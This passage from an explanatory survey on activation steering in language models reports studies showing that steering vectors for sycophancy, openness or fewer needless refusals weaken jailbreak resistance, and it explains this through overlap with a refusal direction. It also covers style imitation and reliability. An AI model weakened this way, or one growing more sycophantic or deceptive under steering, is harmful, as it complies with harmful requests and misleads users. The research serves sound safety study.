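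Some shifts were much larger than these averages. Across all the steering targets, the worst drop on a social behaviour was 76 points. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25 points to the right in one case and 28 points to the left in another. Steered models often failed to give a valid answer (Llama did so two thirds of the time), so the researchers measured political leaning from the probabilities of the two answers. The shift may therefore be hard to see in ordinary conversation.

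Some side effects were beneficial. Of 990 changes on untargeted perspectives, 515 were for the worse, 343 were for the better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were usually larger, however, and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

Side effects depended on the method used to make the vector as well as the behaviour it targeted. On Llama, PCA vectors meant to reduce invented facts also made the model more faithful to supplied texts, while CAA vectors with the same purpose made it less faithful. This suggests that entanglement depends partly on the particular vector, so a different vector for the same behaviour might avoid a given side effect.

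The averages probably understate the entanglement that unrestricted steering would cause. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, and without this filter entanglement often more than doubled. The figures for social behaviours are also less precise than the others. Each behaviour had only about 110 prompts, responses were at most 64 tokens long, and the LLM judge agreed less closely with people than on the other written tests (a kappa of 0.71).

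### Ordinary vectors and jailbreaks

Steering against bias or hallucination changed refusal by less than one point in SteeringSafety, which used harmful requests without jailbreaks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested harmful requests with and without jailbreaks on six chat models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, and found much larger changes when a jailbreak was present.

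The researchers made CAA vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and hallucination. None of the vectors was meant to affect refusal. They applied each one at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how often 100 harmful requests drew an unsafe response.

On direct requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but they are differences between two rates, not relative changes.

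Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, probably because it made the model more compliant. Less intuitively, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or opposing LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

A loss of general capability does not explain these changes. With three of the vectors at their strongest settings, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points on Qwen 14B and 1.5 points on Qwen 32B, two of the models in which jailbreak success changed most. The results were less clear for the other models. Llama 7B lost up to 8.5 points, and Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3. Gemma scored 22% even without steering, which is no better than guessing, so MMLU could not have detected a loss there.

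*Steering Externalities* reports a similar problem, in which vectors made from harmless data to improve truthfulness, reasoning or output format also weakened the models' safeguards.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

The explanation offered in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* is that many steering vectors happen to point partly towards or away from refusal. A model's activations differ between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, and the average difference gives a refusal direction. Let r be this direction, scaled to length 1. Adding αv then moves the activation along r by

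α(v · r) = α × (length of v) × cos(v, r).

For example, adding a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the refusal direction r is −0.3, at a strength of 1.5, moves the activation along r by 1.5 × 10 × (−0.3) = −4.5. This shifts the activation away from refusal, even if the developer only wanted to make the model more open to new ideas.

The researchers tested this account by comparing each vector's cosine with its effect on jailbreaks. They then removed the overlap from every vector and repeated the experiment:

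v′ = v − (v · r)r.

If v = (2, −1, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), then v′ = (2, 0, 0). The table gives the results for one of the two jailbreaks. The last two columns show the average size of the change in jailbreak success, in percentage points, over all behaviours and strengths.

| Model | Correlation between cosine and effect | Change with full vector | Change after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
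| Qwen 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

In every model except the smallest, vectors that pointed away from refusal made the jailbreak more successful. The correlations are very strong, though each is based on only nine vectors. For the other jailbreak and for direct requests, the correlations were between −0.78 and −0.99 in all six models.

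Removing the overlap, however, reduced the effect by only about a fifth, so the overlap causes part of the change in safety but apparently not most of it. As the researchers suggest, refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is only one, or later layers may restore the removed part. Another possibility is that the cosine predicts the effect so well because it reflects some other difference between the vectors.

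*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports more success with a different approach. It uses optimisation to find the harmful part of a vector, while preserving the intended effect and keeping needless refusals within a limit. Removing the single direction this found restored safety with little loss of the intended effect. This is some evidence that the harmful component is separate from the useful one but does not lie exactly along r.

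According to the averages in the table, a typical vector changed the jailbreak's success rate in Llama 7B by only about three points, or three of the 100 requests. The large changes came mainly from the bigger Qwen models. Larger models may be more sensitive to steering, but the same steering strength does not necessarily change the activations by the same amount in each model.

A fall in jailbreak success can come with more refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful but sharply increased these refusals. A vector for awareness of being a language model made jailbreaks more successful and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

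### Reducing needless refusals

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tests steering meant to make models answer more of the harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. It defines "specificity" as how well steering leaves everything else unchanged, and distinguishes general, control and robust specificity. It applies the same tests to a second goal, making models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training.

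| | Reducing needless refusals | Following a supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Answer more harmless requests | Use the text when it contradicts the model's memory |
| General specificity | Keep fluency, knowledge and mathematics | Keep fluency, knowledge and mathematics |
| Control specificity | Still refuse direct harmful requests | Still answer from memory when there is no text |
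| Robust specificity | Still refuse harmful requests that include a jailbreak | Still answer correctly when the text is irrelevant |

The researchers compared five methods on four instruction-tuned models. Four of the methods added a vector calculated from examples that included harmful requests paired with refusals, so the vector should have preserved refusal of those requests. The researchers chose the strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones. The table shows results for DiffMean (the difference of averages) as percentages before and after steering. The safety scores come from a classifier that detects harmful responses, and higher is safer.

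| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 84 → 92 | 84 → 94 | 68 → 100 | 63 → 81 |
| MMLU accuracy | 55 → 48 | 62 → 59 | 49 → 50 | 29 → 29 |
| Safety on direct harmful requests | 97 → 93 | 88 → 86 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 96 |
| Safety on requests with jailbreaks | 55 → 27 | 60 → 44 | 92 → 77 | 60 → 44 |

Steering achieved its goal, and the models still refused most direct harmful requests. But safety against jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points. It fell for all five methods on all four models, by between 5 and 30 points. For Llama 8B, the drop was 19 to 30 percentage points, which the paper's text reports as 35% to 55% of the model's original score.

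Steering mostly preserved general skills. The only statistically significant loss came from a vector trained directly on example responses, which reduced Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. Llama 8B's seven-point drop with DiffMean was not significant, but with only 500 test questions, a real loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, was designed to prevent this kind of side effect. It calculates one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, then removes some of the overlap between them. Safety against jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, which fits the finding that removing the overlap with a single refusal direction only partly solves the problem. Leaving harmful requests out of the other methods' examples made little difference to the results.

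The models' activations may explain why direct requests and jailbreaks gave such different results. When the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than direct harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model answer more of the requests near the harmless ones will also affect the jailbreaks.

Suppose a model refuses any request with a danger score above 5. The question about the prop knife scores 6, a direct harmful request scores 12, and the same harmful request with a jailbreak scores 7. Steering that subtracts 3 from every score lowers these to 3, 9 and 4. The model now answers the question about the prop knife and still refuses the direct request, but it also answers the request with the jailbreak. If refusal works roughly this way, any method that makes a model less cautious about borderline requests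 will have the same problem unless it can tell harmful borderline requests from harmless ones. Prompting or fine-tuning a model to refuse less might well have this problem too, but the study did not compare them.

Another approach aims for a safe answer that stays on topic, without an explicit refusal. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this using separate vectors for different categories of harm.

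### Following a supplied text

The tests with supplied texts produced the same pattern. One question was who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The Arkansas Razorbacks did, but the supplied text names the Duke Blue Devils. The steered model should answer "Duke", because developers often supply documents to correct or update what a model has learned.

All five methods made the models follow such texts more often, by 8 to 27 points. Accuracy without a text changed little, falling by at most 7 points. When the models were given a related but irrelevant text, such as one about the winner in 1996, steering lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 points. With DiffMean, Qwen's accuracy on these questions fell from 25% to 4%.

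The vectors seem to have made the models rely more on whatever text they received, without making them better at judging whether it answered the question. This matters for systems that search for documents automatically, because they often retrieve irrelevant ones. On Qwen, DiffMean raised accuracy by 25 points when the text contained the desired answer and lowered it by 21 points when the text was irrelevant. If every text were one of these two kinds, steering would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 46% of them contained the answer.

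## Writing style

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* defines style as how something is said rather than what is said. A developer might want a model to write more simply, sound like a social media post, or imitate a particular person, and these goals differ in how much of the text has to change. A single attribute, such as formality or the simplicity that Braun and colleagues steered in summaries, varies along one scale. A register is the way people write in a certain situation, such as a business email or a chat with friends, and usually combines several attributes. An author's style combines word choice, sentence rhythm, organisation and point of view, and the same author may use several registers.

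Style is hard to separate from topic because authors have favourite topics as well as habits of phrasing. For example, a columnist might write about chess in short sentences, and a model's activations might have one number for short sentences and another for chess.

| Texts | Short sentences | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| The columnist's texts | 3 | 4 |
| Other people's texts, on other topics | 1 | 0 |
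| A neutral writer's texts, also on chess | 1 | 4 |

Subtracting the other people's average from the columnist's gives (2, 4), a vector that shifts text more toward chess than toward short sentences. Subtracting the neutral writer's average instead gives (2, 0), which changes only sentence length. The comparison text therefore determines how much the vector changes the topic.

### What to subtract

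Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, compared each style with a fixed set of others:

v = average activation for the target style − average activation for all the other styles in the set.

For joy, the other styles were sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, and for Shakespearean English, only modern English. The researchers added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model. When the model was steered towards Shakespearean English and asked to define happiness, it wrote of a soul "freed from the bondage of sorrow".

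A vector for positive sentiment, built from restaurant reviews, also made the model write about food. When asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the steered model described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and varied dinners. Both the positive and the negative reviews were about restaurants, so subtracting one set from the other should have removed most of the topic. Perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service.

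The effect also depended on the prompt. Steering changed the answers to open requests such as "Describe a piece of artwork", but hardly affected the answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. A one-line factual answer leaves little room for style. At high strengths the model sometimes wrote nonsense, in one case repeating the word "sadly".

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced StyleVector, a method for steering a model toward an individual user's style. Individual authors have no fixed set of alternative styles to compare against, so the method compares a user's writing with a neutral version of the same content. For each task in the user's history, such as writing a headline for an article, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write a response. They paired the user's text with this response and averaged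 the differences in last-token activations across the pairs. They then added the resulting vector at one layer of Llama 2 Chat and compared the output with the user's own text using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieved examples in the prompt | LoRA adapter for each user | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
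| Posts on a given topic | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Titles of academic papers | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector helped most with titles and tweets and made almost no difference to abstracts. For example, one user often wrote headlines with a colon and the words "Tips for", and the steered model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". StyleVector needs 0.01 megabytes of storage per user, compared with 17 for an adapter.

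However, ROUGE-L counts shared words whether or not they relate to style. The neutral versions also came from a language model, so part of every user's vector may represent the general difference between human and machine writing. Zhang and colleagues add that a single vector mixes word choice, syntax and organisation, and that their tests used only one kind of writing per user. The results therefore don't show whether a vector made from someone's tweets would suit their emails.

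Another option is to keep the text the same and change the model. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on formal text, then ran each text through the model with and without the adapter. Because both runs use the same text, its content can't directly cause the difference in activations, though the adapter may have learned something about the topics of its training texts.

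The researchers tested this most thoroughly by steering Qwen2.5-7B towards harder or easier explanations of scientific ideas. A judge rated the difficulty of the explanations out of 10, and a wider gap between the ratings for the two directions means more control.

| Method | Difficulty, steered harder | Difficulty, steered easier | Scientific accuracy, harder | Scientific accuracy, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
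| CAA, last token | 5.37 | 4.18 | 8.19 | 7.58 |
| CAA, average over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 7.91 | 6.59 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 8.59 | 6.85 |

Averaging over tokens made far more difference than the adapter did. This makes sense because difficulty is a property of the whole text, and the last token may carry little information about it. Simpler explanations were also less accurate, and on Llama-3.1-8B, Causal-Steer's easier explanations scored only 4.06 for accuracy.

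### Attributes that respond and attributes that don't

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made difference-of-averages vectors for 36 stylistic traits and tested them on two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they searched for the layer and steering strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

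Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective traits on both models. Rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. The researchers suggest that steering works best for styles that models already tend to use and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a constant vector pushes equally at every token. Some traits worked well on only one model, such as emoji on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama.

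The steering vectors came from answers to short questions, such as one about the benefits of exercise. When the researchers used them for summaries and emails, many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly, while the tweet style became stronger. The two tests used different judges and scales, which may explain some of these changes.

Real styles combine several traits, but steering toward more than one at once worked badly. Steering two traits together lowered their average expression by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method used to combine the vectors. On Llama, scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept coherence at 88 or above, compared with 65 or below for the other methods, but expressed the traits less strongly. With four vectors, most methods no longer expressed the traits at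 all.

Steering register can also affect which language the model writes in. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered formality with SAE features in nine languages, including some, such as Amharic and Georgian, that were not used to find the features. About 90% of the outputs stayed in the intended language. Most of the others switched to English, and switches were more common when the steering was towards informality, probably because the model's representation of informal writing is largely English.

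Human readers notice steered style, at least when it is emotional. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, 190 people gave over 7,000 ratings of texts steered towards six emotions. A steering strength of about 0.15 reliably intensified the emotion and kept the text comprehensible. The effect was large for disgust and fear but very small for surprise.

### Imitating the authors of scientific abstracts

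Scientific abstracts are a hard test of style transfer because their conventions leave little room for individual style, and each author tends to write about one field. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a bullet-point outline of a paper and three other abstracts by its first author, then asked for an abstract of the paper in that author's style. All the papers were about AI, and all dated from 2022 or earlier so that no modern language model could have written the originals.

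The researchers, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared six methods. Two were simple prompts, with and without the three examples. A third added a LoRA adapter trained on many authors, which also read the examples in the prompt. The other three methods left the examples out of the prompt:

- Manual steering had the model write a neutral abstract from the outline of each example paper, then subtracted its activations from those of the author's real abstract. The researchers averaged the three differences and added the result at layers 18 to 20, with a strength of 0.875.
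- Learned steering used a small network that turned the three examples directly into a steering vector for each layer.
- A hypernetwork turned the examples into LoRA weights, so that the change could vary with what the model was writing.

To measure style, they trained a classifier to recognise authors and counted how often it attributed the generated abstract to the right author. To measure quality, they had a judge choose between the generated abstract and the author's real one. The table gives both results as percentages, for 203 authors in the training data and 328 who were not.

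| Method | Style accuracy, seen authors | Preferred to the real abstract, seen | Style accuracy, new authors | Preferred to the real abstract, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0 | 97.9 | 22.9 | 97.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.1 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 90.2 |
| LoRA | 49.8 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Manual steering | 34.5 | 94.3 | 26.2 | 95.1 |
| Learned steering | 35.0 | 89.6 | 28.4 | 87.5 |
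| Hypernetwork | 36.5 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
| The real abstracts | 53.2 | – | 41.5 | – |

The classifier identified the right author for 31.0% of abstracts that contained no information about the author's style, compared with about 0.5% by guessing. The outline gives the topic, which is often enough to identify the author. When the LoRA model wrote about one author's paper in another author's style, the classifier recognised the intended author only 0.3% of the time. Either the classifier relies heavily on topic, or the model could not carry the style over to an unfamiliar topic.

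Each method's score should therefore be judged on a scale from 31.0%, the score with no author information, to 53.2%, the score of the real abstracts. Manual steering covered about 16% of that range, the hypernetwork 25% and LoRA 85%. There was one test abstract for each of the 203 seen authors, and the classifier recognised 70 with manual steering and 63 with no author information. A difference of seven abstracts is slight evidence that steering captured an author's style. The hypernetwork's result on new authors is more convincing, at about 103 of 328 compared with 75.

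LoRA imitated authors best, but the judge preferred its abstracts to the human originals only 38.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the model's ordinary abstracts. Popp and colleagues found frequent repetition in LoRA's abstracts, so part of this fall reflects worse text. But the fall probably exaggerates the damage. The 97.9% rate suggests that the judge strongly favors machine prose, whereas a perfect imitation of the author would be about as good as the original and score around 50%. Much of the fall could therefore come from imitating the authors well. In contrast to LoRA's repetitive abstracts, fine-tuned base models stayed more fluent than steered ones in Macocco and colleagues' topic tests.

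### Two unrelated directions with similar results

Manual and learned steering had almost the same style accuracy on seen authors, 34.5% and 35.0%, a difference of one abstract. Yet their vectors had an average cosine of −0.03 to −0.05 at the three layers, which is what two unrelated vectors would give. Both kinds of vector were roughly a fifth to a third of the length of the activation, but the manual ones concentrated the change in a few components, while the learned ones spread it over many.

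Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can support style steering, so researchers can't judge a style vector by its similarity to another that works. For example, one vector might shorten the sentences while the other changes the vocabulary, and either change could help the classifier. Both vectors may instead make the text more like human writing in general, without capturing the individual author. Steering with another author's vector would help to test this, but the study didn't include that control. The scores may also be similar because neither method did much, as the gains were only seven or eight abstracts.

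The choice of layers had a much larger effect. In a validation test at a strength of 1, manual steering reached 36.0% accuracy at layers 18 to 20 and 35.0% at layers 20 to 22. When applied at all 36 layers, accuracy fell to 2.5%, far below what is possible from the topic alone, so the text had presumably stopped resembling the intended abstract. A single manual vector moves the activation by about a third of the activation's length, and these changes accumulate across layers.

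Steering every layer does not always cause a collapse. Learned steering at all 36 layers kept accuracy at 35.0%, because the network could make smaller changes at more sensitive layers. Restricting it to layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy by only one point and raised the preference rate from 89.6% to 97.5%. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* also steered every layer, but at a strength of about 0.15, for a total of about 5 over 32 layers. The total was 36 in the test that collapsed and 3 in the one that worked. The comparison is rough because the vectors differ in length, but it suggests that total steering strength matters more than the number of layers.

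### One direction for each aspect of style

If an author's style has many parts, a single vector may blur them together. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) therefore makes a separate direction for each part. The task is to rewrite a text in another author's style without changing its meaning, given a sample of that author's writing.

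Researchers at the University of Maryland considered seven aspects of style, including syntax and vocabulary, and used four in their main tests: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. For each aspect, the model rewrote the author's sample four times, reversing only that aspect. For example, it made a figurative passage literal but kept its meaning. The steering direction for the aspect is the activation of the original sample minus the average activation of the four rewrites.

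GPT-4.1 judged that vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites meant to change vocabulary, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. Reorganising a passage tends to change its wording and tone too.

Every pair of directions pointed partly the same way. After the researchers removed this shared component, however, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, so a simple average would cancel some of what distinguishes them. Their method, A3S, merges the directions with weights:

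v = Σ (Rₖ + Aₖ) × vₖ.

For each entry of the vector, Rₖ is aspect k's share of the total size, and Aₖ is larger when the aspect's direction agrees with the others. For example, if an entry is 3 for tone and −1 for structure, the average is 1. Weighting by Rₖ alone gives 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, which keeps more of the larger value.

On development data, where the style score could fall below zero, this merging method scored 0.485, compared with 0.442 for a plain average. But figurative language alone scored 0.463, so merging four aspects was only slightly better than using the best one. A single StyleVector direction scored 0.055, though it preserved meaning better. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from comparing the sample with targeted rewrites, and less from combining directions.

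A3S also chooses a steering strength for each text. It starts from the average strength that worked for earlier texts and generates a rewrite. If the rewrite is usable, A3S raises the strength in steps of 0.05 until the text starts repeating itself or fails to end. If the first attempt fails, A3S lowers the strength instead. It then searches within the usable range, favouring strong steering but penalising output probabilities far from those of the unsteered model. Choosing the strength this way gave a better balance of style and meaning than any fixed strength, but it requires generating each text several times.

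The next table shows results for Reddit posts. All methods used Qwen3-4B except TinyStyler, a smaller model trained to imitate authors. LUAR and StyleCAV are models that compare the styles of two texts. All scores run from 0 to 1 except length, which is relative to the original post.

| Method | Style match, LUAR | Style match, StyleCAV | Meaning kept | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a description of the author's register | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 25.56 |
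| Prompt that covers the same aspects as A3S | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 17.30 |
| Konen and colleagues' style vector | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 2.24 |
| StyleVector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 1.58 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 4.40 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 1.26 |

A3S preserved meaning best and kept the posts close to their original length, while the prompted model wrote texts many times longer. A simpler prompt that only asked the model to imitate the sample scored higher on style than A3S, but largely by copying the sample's wording. The LUAR scores in the table differ too little to support much of a conclusion. TinyStyler's lead on StyleCAV is also hard to interpret, because it was trained with the same kind of style representation.

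Tran and colleagues therefore asked people to compare A3S with TinyStyler on 70 short Reddit examples. Excluding ties, the raters preferred A3S in 114 of 185 judgments (61.6%), even though TinyStyler had been trained on Reddit posts. GPT-4.1 chose A3S in 71.2% of comparisons for Reddit posts, 80.8% for tweets and 93.9% for longer texts. A3S had the advantage of a larger model, and the raters did not compare A3S with prompting.

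A3S lost most of its advantage over TinyStyler when the task was only to make text more or less formal. GPT-4.1 preferred A3S in 50% of cases and TinyStyler in 45%. This fits the idea that separate directions help mainly when a style has several parts.

### Heads that carry style

Steering attention heads, as ITI also does, is a narrower intervention than steering the residual stream. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that produce a model's persona. They calculated difference-of-means vectors at the input and output of every attention module and multilayer perceptron. The persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and changed little after that.

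Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the whole layer's persona vector. The same three heads scored high for all six personas they tested, and they named these heads style modulation heads. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) instead selects style heads with linear probes, as ITI does, using pairs of answers that differ only in style. It selects heads for truthfulness separately.

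To check that the heads mattered, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the high-scoring heads in three layers to zero, one after another. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect.

They then compared steering the three heads with steering larger parts of the model. For each option, they calculated the average persona score it could reach with coherence of at least 80 out of 100. For a humorous persona in Qwen, steering the residual stream after the multilayer perceptron, the usual place, reached 17.8, compared with 29.6 for the best of the other broad options and 60.7 for the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For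 hallucination, steering the residual stream after attention reached 56.3, and steering the heads reached 38.5.

MMLU and perplexity were again poor measures of text quality. With residual-stream steering, MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

The name "style modulation heads" is broader than the evidence. The study used six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser"), which affect what a model says as well as how it says it. It did not test whether the same heads control formality or an author's sentence rhythm. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers found such heads spread over several layers, so steering three heads in one layer may not be enough in those models.

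## Reliability across prompts, concepts and training data

Most steering scores are averages over many prompts, so a good score can hide prompts on which steering does nothing or does the opposite of what the developer wanted. Anyone who applies one vector to every conversation needs to know how often these failures happen.

Suppose a researcher steers a model to accept changes to its goals and tests it on six questions. Each question has one answer that shows this behaviour and one that doesn't. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's, so it is positive when the first answer is more probable.

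| Question | Logit difference before | Shift | Logit difference after | Does the answer show the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +3 | 2 | No → yes |
| 2 | −4 | +2.5 | −1.5 | No → no |
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 3 | Yes → yes |
| 4 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1 | No → yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Yes → no |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | 1 | Yes → yes |
| Average or total | −0.17 | +1 | 0.83 | 3 of 6 → 4 of 6 |

The vector is less successful than its positive average shift and the one additional answer showing the behaviour suggest. A third of the questions moved the wrong way, and on question 5 the model switched to the wrong answer. A vector that shifted every question by 0.8 would have a smaller average effect but be more dependable. It would produce four answers with the behaviour, without reversing any.

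### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation between inputs, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested CAA on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a single behaviour or opinion, with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They measured the logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive when steering works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

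The slopes varied widely within every set of questions. In several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Some behaviours were unsteerable, with a typical slope close to zero. For other behaviours, the slopes fell into two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero, which suggests that the vector's effect depended on some difference between two kinds of question.

The format of the answers was one such cue. The answer that showed the behaviour could be A or B, and in some sets also Yes or No. Tan and colleagues balanced these options in the training examples, which should keep the letter out of the average, but the vectors often still worked better for one option than the other. The vector for accepting neutral changes to the model's goals worked better when the matching answer was B, while the vector for awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. The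 format explained much of the variation between questions in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 of these question sets. They made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a strength of 1. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

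Changing the training prompts did not help much. The seven types tested differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. All seven had a positive average effect and none was clearly best, but steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed similarly, much like the unrelated style vectors in the abstract-writing experiment.

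Both studies tested difference-of-averages vectors on models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures may not apply to learned methods such as A-PSR. They also measured shifts in the probabilities of single-token answers. As question 6 in the example shows, a shift in the wrong direction does not necessarily change the model's answer.

### Predicting which behaviours will respond

Braun and colleagues found two measures that predict how well a vector will work, and a developer can calculate both from the training activations. The first is how closely the training pairs agree in direction. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and v is the average of all the differences, then

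agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v).

Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and the agreement is 0.89. If the differences are instead (2, 5) and (2, −5), the average is still (2, 0), but the agreement is only 0.37. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second it describes neither pair well.

The second measure is how well the vector separates the activations with the behaviour from those without it. The researchers projected all the activations onto the line between the two averages and calculated

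d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups along the line, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2. In the second case the groups overlap heavily.

Behaviours with higher agreement or better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. This suggests that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well. More data would not solve that problem, because adding pairs cannot make the pairs agree with each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis on the same question sets, compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above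 0.95 with the 500-pair vector, so the 250 pairs used for steering were enough to give a stable average.

The gap between the positive and negative examples did not, on its own, predict steering success in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (November 2025, also circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*). Across 50 behaviours, the correlation between the two was −0.045. The paper describes the gap as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so it is not entirely clear which one the correlation uses. Under either reading, the result does not contradict the findings on d′, because d′ divides the gap by the spread of the examples. In the example of the two sets of pairs, the gap is 2 in both, and only the agreement differs.

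### Fifty behaviours in five categories

The same study compared steering with prompting on Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, the researchers made a difference-of-averages vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the responses showed the behaviour on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
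| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth category, style and format, varied a lot. Steering could produce double spacing, but it was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

The researchers conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. But the model has some of that knowledge, since it imitated Marie Curie convincingly when prompted. The result may show only that adding one constant vector at one layer did not bring out that knowledge.

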